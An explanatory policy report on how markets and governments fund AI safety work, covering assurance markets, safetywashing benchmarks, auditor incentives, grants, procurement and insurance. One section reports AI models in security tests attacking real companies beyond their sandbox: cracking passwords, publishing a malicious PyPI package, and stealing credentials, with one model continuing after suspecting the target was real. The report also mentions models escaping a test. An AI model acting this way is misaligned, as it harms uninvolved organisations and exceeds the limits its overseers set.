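*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, published by the UK government in November 2024, estimated that 524 companies supplied AI assurance in Britain. The government defines assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate whether an AI system is trustworthy. The companies employed about 12,600 people, and their gross value added (roughly their sales minus what they bought from other companies) was about £1 billion a year. The government thought this figure could pass £6.5 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 18% a year.

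The billion pounds is about 17 times AISI's annual budget, but very little of it pays for the kind of research AISI does. Only 84 of the 524 companies specialised in AI assurance. The others included businesses that sell it along with consulting, software or other services. The definition of the market is also broad enough to include an auditor who checks whether a recruitment tool treats men and women equally, and a consultant who helps a bank document its chatbot. Both may prevent real harm, but they mostly apply existing methods.

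The forecast depends heavily on how many organisations adopt AI and whether they choose or are required to buy outside checks. A law requiring audits could quickly create a large market, even if the audits didn't make anyone safer. Market size is therefore a poor measure of how much this spending improves safety.

In September 2025, a government roadmap listed obstacles to growth, including the uncertain quality of assurance services and a shortage of skilled staff. Assessors also often couldn't get enough information about the systems they were supposed to check. More sales alone won't fix these problems. If buyers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, the cheaper company may win the contract.

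### Does trust increase sales?

AI developers and governments often argue that safety work pays for itself by increasing trust. FAS cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI, and expects this lack of trust to slow the spread of useful products. It also argues that companies need better security to win customers in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare.

However, many people use AI without trusting it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of those surveyed, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

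Survey questions about trust are also vague. Someone who says "I don't trust AI" may fear losing their job or dislike the people who run AI companies, and better testing of a chatbot would address neither concern. Others may have no use for the product. Employees often use whatever software their employer buys, whether they trust it or not.

Distrust could still reduce sales in ways these surveys miss. A lawyer might use a chatbot for emails but not for contracts, and so pay for the cheapest subscription, but a survey would count the lawyer as a regular user. A hospital might reject a diagnostic tool after its doctors raise doubts, and the surveys would not include the hospital.

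A company could run an experiment to measure how much independent testing increases sales. Suppose it offers an AI product to 2,000 similar businesses at the same price, and tells a random half of them that an independent tester has checked it. If 230 of the businesses that were told buy the product, compared with 200 of those that weren't, the test has brought in about 30 extra customers. At £10,000 profit each, they would bring in £300,000, enough to pay for a £200,000 test. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the company would need a larger trial before relying on the result.

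A safer company might also get its extra sales mainly by taking customers from its rivals, as in Tsoy's model. Its safety spending can then be profitable while doing little to increase the total use of AI.

General trust in AI raises the opposite problem, because a company that behaves well can't keep the benefit to itself. If one company's chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, people may become wary of every chatbot. A careful company then loses sales because of a careless one, and has less reason to pay for safety. And if an impressive certificate raises sales as much as safety improvements do, some companies will buy the certificate instead of improving safety.

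### Does the market pay for the most important work?

A piece of safety research is easiest to sell if the seller can keep non-payers from using it, if buyers can judge how good it is, and if the buyer would otherwise suffer the harm. A filter, an interpretability tool and a published theorem about alignment do very differently on these tests:

| | Can the seller exclude non-payers? | Can buyers judge its quality? | Would the buyer suffer the harm? |
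|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for a chatbot | Yes | Partly | Often |
| Interpretability tool | Yes, if the method stays private | Only partly | Sometimes |
| Published alignment theorem | No | Experts can check the proof, but not easily its relevance | No more than anyone else |

A filter is the easiest safety product to sell. The seller runs it as a service and can cut off anyone who stops paying. Before buying it, a bank can send it 1,000 known attacks and 1,000 ordinary questions, then count the mistakes. The bank also has a clear reason to pay, since it would lose money and customers if its chatbot revealed account details.

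But the bank will choose settings that suit its own business. Suppose the filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary questions. On a day with 100 attacks and a million ordinary questions, it stops 95 attacks and blocks 10,000 ordinary questions. The bank may accept this if the attackers are trying to steal its customers' money. If they want help with a weapon, the bank would be tempted to loosen the filter, because the victims would be strangers and the blocked questions would still annoy its own customers.

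Interpretability is harder to sell as a safety product. A buyer can check whether suppressing the pattern a tool found stops a model from flattering users, but can't easily tell whether the tool missed another pattern that causes something worse.

Customers may also want interpretability for reasons unrelated to safety. Goodfire has worked with the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, to study what a model trained on DNA had learned about biology. If drug companies pay for this kind of work, Goodfire could use the profits to improve tools that safety researchers also use. But the profits could also lead it to spend more time on biology and less on checking whether advanced models deceive people.

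There is almost no market for a theorem. A mathematician might prove that, under certain conditions, a training method never rewards a model for deceiving its supervisors. Once she published the proof, every developer could use it for free. Other mathematicians could check it, but a buyer would want to know whether the conditions hold for a real model with billions of parameters, and finding out might take years. She could earn money by advising companies on how to apply the result. Until then, she would need a salary from a university, a grant or a developer willing to wait.

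FAS expects companies to fix problems such as bad customer service and car crashes but to neglect costly basic research on how models develop unexpected abilities. Work on the largest risks often has few of the features that make a product easy to sell, so sales will fund little of it.

### When a safety score measures something else

A government might hope to pay only for safety work that measurably succeeds, which requires scores that measure safety and not just a model's capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, meet this requirement. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

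They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They weighted the test results to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, and the score captured about 71% of it. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

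| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | How good people would find the model's replies | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to tricks that people use to get past safeguards | −31% |
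| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with each other. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench behave like capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely track capability. Dan Hendrycks, the senior author, was partly criticising his own work, since he had helped create ETHICS.

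A company can improve its scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind, which reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a measure of safety. In that part, the model is given a text that states the answer. It might be told that the older of two colleagues forgot a meeting, then asked who forgot it. BBQ includes these questions as a comparison with more ambiguous ones. Scores on them had a 77% correlation with capability, because the questions mostly test reading.

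Researchers, like companies, have a reason to describe ordinary capability work as safety research, since doing so may help them win grants. People may also assume that anything a well-known safety team publishes is safety research. A public funder could ask applicants to show that their method improves safety more than a general improvement in ability would. The NSF could use that measurement to apply its rule against funding work that improves safety only as a side effect.

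A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A medical chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers because it is more capable is safer for its patients. The finding mainly shows that such problems will probably shrink as companies build better models, so they need less public money. Problems with a negative correlation are likely to grow. The more capable models in the study contained more knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and larger models will retain it unless developers deliberately remove it.

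How researchers use a benchmark also matters. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. The two models compared had the same design and original training, so the gain didn't come from a bigger model. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can help but argue that researchers often stop doing so once a benchmark becomes popular.

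The study can't show why the scores are correlated. The most capable models often come from companies that can also afford more safety training, which could explain some of the correlation. But among 27 base models, which haven't yet had this training, the correlation for TruthfulQA was lower but still 70%, which partly answers the objection.

The figures are also imprecise because the study used only 26 chat models. It found a correlation of 62% for a public ranking called Chatbot Arena, but a different selection of similar models could give anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a benchmark that separated safety from capability then may not now. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement as training methods change.

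### When paid testing fails

Even a well-funded company that sells safety tests can cause harm while running them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests run by Irregular. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the test machines connected.

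In the most serious case, a fictional company shared its name with a real internet domain. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't get into the simulated target, so it found the real company online and attacked that instead. In four runs, it got in through weak passwords and unprotected parts of the system. It took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, read a made-up guide that told new employees to install a software package that didn't exist. Claude created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, a public library of Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to download it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), 15 real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. One belonged to a security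 company whose scanner automatically installed new packages to check them. Claude stole login details from the scanner and used them to get further into that company's systems.

The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real and unrelated to the exercise.

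*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure. Anthropic said the models hadn't tried to escape or pursue aims of their own, and had received false information about internet access. This is a reasonable explanation for much of what happened, but Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had worked out that it was probably dealing with a real company. In two of the four runs, it wrongly decided that the company must be part of the test. The research model faced a similar situation and stopped, so the faulty setup can't be the whole explanation.

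Anthropic also said that neither it nor Irregular had known about the mistake. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found all three only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. It began the review because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the attacks until Anthropic told them.

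The break-ins occurred in six of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But a testing company may carry out hundreds of thousands of runs, so it can expect even a failure this rare to happen several times. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular would have found the break-ins from the test scores, because a model can get an ordinary score while attacking someone else's computer.

The incidents also show how the three tests apply to evaluation itself. Irregular can refuse to work for a developer that doesn't pay. But Anthropic couldn't easily judge whether Irregular's testing was secure, and the organisations harmed weren't customers of its testing service. Ordinary competition would do little to protect those organisations unless they could sue or a developer chose to protect them anyway. Anthropic promised to monitor test records more closely and check outside testers' systems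 more carefully. It also said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

Models also attacked real targets during AISI's tests, so public ownership wouldn't have solved the problem. Testers need to block the internet connection at the network level, check that the block works before each test, and have someone watch for unexpected activity. These precautions cost money and don't improve the test score that the customer is buying, so a developer that compares testers only on price and speed will tend to choose one that spends less on precautions.

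## How can governments help safety research reach the market?

A government can help a safety product reach the market by paying someone to develop it or by giving more customers a reason to buy it. Suppose a start-up wants to build software that catches AI agents misusing hospital records. A grant would help it write the software, but no hospital would have to buy it. If the government required every hospital to monitor its AI agents, the start-up would have customers, but it might run out of money before the software was ready.

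Public money for development may only replace what investors would have spent anyway, a problem economists call crowding out. Rules that create customers may lead them to buy the cheapest safety check that satisfies the rule.

### Does public money replace private money?

Evidence on crowding out in AI safety is lacking, so the best guide is research on energy, medicine and defence. Studies in all three fields have difficulty isolating the effect of a grant, because funders try to pick good projects, and good projects tend to do well with or without one.

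*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) avoids this problem by studying a US Department of Energy grant programme for small firms. Officials rank the applicants in each competition and fund those above a cut-off. The last firm to win and the first to lose are probably very similar, so if winners near the cut-off go on to do much better, the grant is the likely reason. A later report for the Department of Energy (2019) uses the same method on data from 1995 to 2013.

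An early-stage grant of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. According to the National Academies, it also increased the firm's patent count, weighted by citations from other patents, by at least 30%. The rise in venture funding suggests that the grants did not crowd out private money. The government spent about $1.7 million on grants for each additional firm that found investors.

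Howell found that the grants helped most when firms had trouble raising money. The firms used the grants to build working prototypes, which persuaded investors. Investors probably weren't treating the grant itself as a seal of approval.

A second grant of about $1 million did much less. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that its only measurable effect was a slight increase in patents. Almost 40% of the firms that won the first grant never applied for the second, and many of these had already found private investors. The larger grants therefore went disproportionately to firms that private investors had not funded.

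*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Each NIH review committee covers one field of science and ranks applications on many diseases. A diabetes project has a better chance of funding if the committee's other applications happen to be weak that year. Some areas of research therefore get extra money for reasons unrelated to their commercial promise. The researchers could trace which company patents later drew on the work.

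In an earlier version, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) estimate that an extra $10 million of NIH money leads to 2.3 more private patents, net of any patents lost because companies cut back their own research in response. About half the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for, which fits Nelson's point that nobody can foresee who will benefit from basic research.

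Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied defence research in a range of mostly rich countries. They used the fact that military budgets change largely because of wars and politics. When a country spends more on military research, aerospace gets far more of the increase than food manufacturing, whatever the business prospects of either. In their 2019 working paper, a 10% rise in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research in the same industry. If a government spent £100m in an industry and companies spent £400m, another £10m of public money would lead companies to spend about £17m more. Companies also employed more researchers, so the extra spending didn't just go on higher salaries.

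These studies are good evidence that public research money doesn't usually displace private money, but weaker evidence that a safety grant would attract private money. A better battery, drug or aircraft part has ready buyers, while a published method for finding an AI model's hidden abilities may never have a paying customer. If there are no customers, though, there is also little private money for the grant to displace.

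Public funding is more likely to crowd out private research where companies already do the work, as with much interpretability research. The AI safety field has only about 600 technical staff, so a new public project may hire someone who would otherwise have done similar research at a company. ARIA avoided crowding out companies when it cancelled £18 million of machine learning work that they were about to do anyway.

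Howell's results apply best to small firms that are short of money. The effects she found were also larger for hardware companies than for software companies, and most safety start-ups write software. Safety start-ups that have already raised tens of millions from investors don't need $150,000 for a prototype, but a university team with an untested idea for monitoring AI agents might.

None of the three studies measured anything like safety. A company can patent a drug and attract investors even if the drug doesn't work well. AI researchers also often publish their methods without patenting them.

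### Britain's funds for safety companies

Britain has tried several ways of funding supply. The £25 million fund for British cyber defence companies is a challenge fund, in which the government describes a problem and companies compete for money to solve it. Challenge funds suit problems that officials can state precisely, such as detecting an AI agent inside a power company's network within five minutes. They suit basic research less well, because nobody knows in advance what the answer will look like.

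The fund is part of a £60 million National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks. HM Treasury is also planning a regulatory sandbox, where companies could test such agents on important infrastructure under supervision. The sandbox could matter as much as the grants, since a water company is unlikely to run an untested AI agent on its network. A security executive quoted in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) pointed out that it isn't yet clear when the tools will be ready or how far they will act without human approval.

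The UK's AI Assurance Innovation Fund is closer to safety research, as it is meant to support new ways to check highly capable AI systems. The government promised £11 million for the fund in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) and planned a first round of applications for spring 2026. In January 2026, it also signed a four-year contract, worth £10.5 million before tax, with the National Physical Laboratory to run a Centre for AI Measurement (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The department awarded the contract directly, saying there was no reasonable alternative supplier.

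ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the centre is part of the £11 million fund, and NPL calls it a "cornerstone" of the fund. If the fund pays for the whole contract, only about £500,000 before tax is left for everyone else, and with tax included the contract exceeds the fund. The government may have found extra money, since in July OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) still described the fund as supporting pilot projects and prototypes.

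There is still a good case for the centre. NPL maintains Britain's measurement standards, and agreed ways of measuring an AI system are a public good that no start-up can easily sell. Start-ups also need somewhere to prove that their new testing tools work. But the contract's published targets are for activities, such as at least three research outputs a year and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. The number of assurance companies that adopt NPL's methods would be a better measure of success.

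The Sovereign AI Fund instead buys shares in companies. If the government pays £5 million for 10% of a company that is later worth £200 million, its stake is worth £20 million (if the company has issued no more shares), enough for four more investments of the same size. If the company fails, the government loses the £5 million. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* compares the £500 million Sovereign AI programme to a state-backed venture capital fund. The programme also offers companies time on public supercomputers and visa decisions within one working day.

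In October 2026 HM Treasury added £60 million to the fund, partly so that it could expand into robotics and manufacturing. This is industrial policy, and a government shouldn't count it as safety spending. The fund's first shareholding was in Callosum, which works on AI infrastructure. In November the fund backed Fractile, which designs AI chips, in a funding round of more than £500 million that valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Fractile could probably have raised the same sum without the state, given how much private money was on offer, although ministers may have wanted a stake for other reasons, such as keeping the company in Britain.

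Government shareholding could help a company that sells filters or monitoring, because the company can grow and repay the investment, but it can't do much for a mathematician with a theorem. It also gives the government a financial stake in AI companies doing well, which creates a conflict of interest if the government has to decide whether to delay one of their products.

### Making developers buy audits

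The quickest way to create customers for safety testing is to require it by law, as SB 315 in Illinois does for frontier developers. A developer subject to such a rule can't save money by skipping an outside audit, and its rivals can't undercut it by skipping theirs.

AB 1405, a California bill that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed a public register on which AI auditors would have to enrol, with a way to report misconduct. The register would help buyers find out who sells audits and whether anyone has complained about them, though it wouldn't require anyone to buy one.

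The British government is trying to solve the same problem through training. It considered certifying auditors, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms, and chose to start with auditors because the market was too young for the other two. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes a new consortium that will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need, and an account of the information they need from clients. Professional certificates would come later.

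An audit mandate for frontier developers creates a small market. If six developers each paid £5 million a year, auditors would earn £30 million, and spending a tenth of that on better methods would fund £3 million of research. Even that amount depends on how the rule defines an audit. If any audit satisfies the rule, a firm that invents a better test has higher costs than one that doesn't and may lose the contract.

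A federal mandate would be hard to pass. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 votes it needs to pass the Senate, but that Congress is much less likely to override a veto by President Trump at today's level of concern. An override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

For now, the nearest thing to a national audit rule is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The agreement fits on a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

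1. Controls on the company's models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to other computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met Trump administration officials and set some, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

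The deadlines should bring auditors some business quickly, and a public promise is embarrassing to break. But the accord doesn't include a common testing method or a government-appointed auditor. Four weeks is also a short time to choose an auditor for the world's most advanced AI models. A company that wants to meet the date may pick whichever auditor is available, and the accord doesn't prevent it from choosing the least demanding one.

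### Should companies choose their own auditors?

An auditor who gives a client bad news may lose the client. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where the most polluting factories have to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. The factories had always chosen and paid the auditors themselves.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test an alternative, and published the results in 2013. They took 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

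- The regulator assigned the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back to some of the factories soon afterwards and measured the pollution again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the ordinary system, auditors working for the factories reported that 7% of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

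Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more accurately under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from who the auditors were. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It would also be harder to repeat with AI. A technician can measure the particles from a chimney again and get a clear answer, but two competent testers may disagree about whether a model is hiding an ability. Gujarat also has many people who can measure smoke, while very few firms can audit a frontier model, so assigning auditors at random would make less difference.

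Still, each company under the accord hires and pays its own auditor, as companies did in Gujarat's old system. Developers could instead pay into a shared fund, and a government body could choose the auditors and pay them from it. AISI or its American counterpart could then repeat a random tenth of the tests. If audits cost £30 million a year, this would add around £3 million. To measure the auditors' accuracy, the institute could plant a hidden ability in a model and see which auditors found it.

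A regulator could combine this with a register like California's and remove auditors whose results repeatedly turned out to be wrong. The register alone wouldn't be enough, because a qualified, enrolled auditor can still be afraid of losing its biggest client.

### Do the costs favour big companies?

Much of the cost of an audit is the same for a large company as for a small one. A £2 million audit would take 20% of the income of a company with sales of £10 million, but only 0.004% for a company with sales of £50 billion. Large developers may therefore welcome rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, and Tsoy's model suggests that a strict minimum standard could drive some firms out of the market.

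The best estimates for AI come from a 2021 study for the European Commission, in which Andrea Renda and colleagues examined the cost of the EU's planned rules for high-risk AI. They estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. These forecasts predate the final rules, and a company that already had such a system would pay less.

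Similar evidence comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure computer products. A 2021 survey cited in the UK roadmap found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms didn't apply because of the cost.

Buyers can also respond to regulation by dropping small suppliers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors within a week of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, taking effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, although it lasted in advertising, where regulators were paying most attention.

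Audits of frontier models are too new for comparable figures to exist. But the objection is weaker for these models, because a company that can afford to train one can afford an audit. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety disclosure, applies its strictest requirements only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and an audit law could use a similar threshold.

The objection is stronger for small companies that build products on someone else's model. If each had to commission a full audit before selling to a hospital, many would give up. A cheaper rule would require the frontier developer to pay for one thorough audit of the model and the smaller company to test only what it had added.

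### The government as a customer

Governments buy a lot of software, so they can create demand for safety without a new law. The US government created demand for airbags this way in the mid-1980s, when few car buyers could get them. It ordered about 5,000 Ford cars with airbags for its own staff, which gave Ford a reason to build them and a chance to see how they performed on the road.

A health service could likewise refuse to buy a diagnostic tool until an independent tester had tried it on the service's own patient records. Every company that wanted the contract would then need a test, and other hospitals could use the results. According to techUK, buyers have begun to write such conditions into contracts, and investors and insurers increasingly ask for similar evidence. techUK represents technology companies, some of which sell assurance, so it has an interest in reporting strong demand.

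Britain also buys unfinished products. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes the first four contests of a procurement scheme, launched in August 2026. One of them, run with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for tools that test the security of AI agents and help organisations manage their risks. The other three cover health service productivity, efficient computing and defence.

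The scheme is for technology that has moved past early research but hasn't yet been shown to work in practice. The government can pay some of the money upfront, which helps companies that don't have the cash reserves public contracts usually require. The companies keep their intellectual property and can sell the product to others. A company that built an agent-testing tool for the government could therefore offer it to banks the following year and name the government as a customer.

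The October 2026 Budget expanded the scheme, partly to cover AI security and assurance. HM Treasury first gave the increase as £60 million, while techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts it at £80 million. The higher figure fits better with the total of £140 million that Professional Security reports for Sovereign AI, of which £60 million goes to the investment fund, leaving £80 million.

Public buyers who don't understand AI may ask for a certificate just because it is easy to check, and companies will then compete to get the certificate cheaply. Also, if a government needs a tool that no other customer wants, the supplier will depend on the next public contract.

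### Promising to buy what doesn't exist yet

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a future product at a set price if it passes an agreed test. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Manufacturers received up to $7 a dose at first and agreed to charge no more than $3.50 for later doses.

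Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the scheme in 2020. Companies had nearly finished developing suitable vaccines when it began, so it mainly encouraged them to build factories and supply poor countries sooner. It is less clear how well such a promise works when the science is still uncertain, as it usually is in AI safety.

A commitment for AI safety might cover a test that detects whether a model is hiding its abilities. Suppose the test would cost £20m to develop, and ten AI developers would each pay £1m for it. The inventor would lose £10m, so no company would start. The government could then promise to add £1.5m to each of the first ten sales, provided the test finds at least 90% of the abilities that independent researchers planted in trial models and raises few false alarms.

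| | Without the promise | With £1.5m added per sale | With £3m added per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from ten sales | £10m | £25m | £40m |
| Profit if the test works | −£10m | £5m | £20m |
| Expected profit with a 50% chance of success | −£15m | −£7.5m | £0 |

If success were certain, a promise of £15m would be enough. If the company thought it had a 50% chance of success, it would need £30m to break even on average. The riskier the research, the more the government has to offer. But taxpayers pay nothing if the test fails or if no developer wants it.

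The main advantage of an advance commitment over a prize is that the inventor is paid only when customers buy. A prize goes to whoever passes the trial, even if the winning test is so slow that no AI developer would use it. In return for the extra payments, the government could also require the inventor to charge later customers no more than, say, £100,000, so that smaller developers could afford the test.

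The hard part is writing the specification, because a test that works on today's models may fail on the next generation, whereas a vaccine that works this year will probably work next year. The contract could make each payment depend on a new trial with recent models, but companies would then face more risk and want more money. They would also have to trust future governments to pay, so the money should sit in a separate fund from the start. A small research team would still need a grant or an investor to pay its salaries until the first sale.

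### Making insurers pay for research

Insurance could also create demand, because insurers save money when research prevents claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that compulsory insurance for frontier developers could pay for safety research that none of them would fund alone. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells audits and insurance, but the company didn't fund the article.

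Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because an insured company loses less when something goes wrong. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by charging risky customers more, making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting them and refusing claims for losses caused by gross negligence. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when these efforts, together with any research the insurer pays for, outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages.

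In the earlier example, none of the six companies would pay £10m alone for a method worth at least £3m to each of them. Now suppose the law requires all six to insure with a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and the method would reduce each company's claims by at least £3m. The mutual could spend £10m on the method, save at least £18m in claims, and pass the difference on through lower premiums. No company could stay out and let the others pay, as it could in a voluntary pool.

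If the law made the companies liable for the £20m of fraud against outsiders, the mutual would count that too. Without liability, the mutual loses nothing from the fraud and has no reason to prevent it.

Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government action. The law should cover catastrophes but not everyday errors, because customers already punish a company whose chatbot gives bad advice. It should also make clear who is liable. Trout favours rules under which victims don't have to prove the developer was at fault, or under which a single party is responsible for all claims.

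He also wants one specialised insurer instead of several, because research by one insurer would also help its competitors, and the spillover problem would return. Competing insurers might also win business by charging too little or inspecting too leniently. A monopoly can overcharge, but a mutual's customers own it, so most of the excess would belong to them.

Finally, the law would have to ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by a single company that cover only that company. A developer that pays premiums to its own captive is just moving money between its own accounts, which spreads no risk and gives nobody outside the company a reason to check its work.

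American nuclear power offers a partial precedent. If one reactor has a large accident, federal law can require the owners of all the others to contribute to the compensation, so each owner has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and spread good practice. But public regulators were also inspecting the plants, so later improvements can't be attributed to insurance alone.

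A mutual for AI would be harder to finance. If six developers each paid £50 million a year, it would collect £300 million. It could spend a tenth of that, £30 million, on research, which is more than the £27 million in the Alignment Project's first round. But a £100 billion disaster would use up more than 300 years of premiums. The mutual would need either the right to collect more from its members afterwards, as in the nuclear scheme, or a government guarantee, which would bring back some of the moral hazard.

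Setting fair premiums would also be difficult, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet and all six developers might share the same weakness. Trout points to insurers that have priced the risks of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Rough premiums could still be useful if careless developers paid more than careful ones. But to set them, the insurer would need to inspect unreleased models made by the companies that owned it. Those companies might agree to fund better tests but vote against research that could show their next model was too dangerous to release. Independent directors and public inspectors could limit this conflict of interest. But no insurer would have a financial reason to prevent a disaster that left nobody alive to make a claim.
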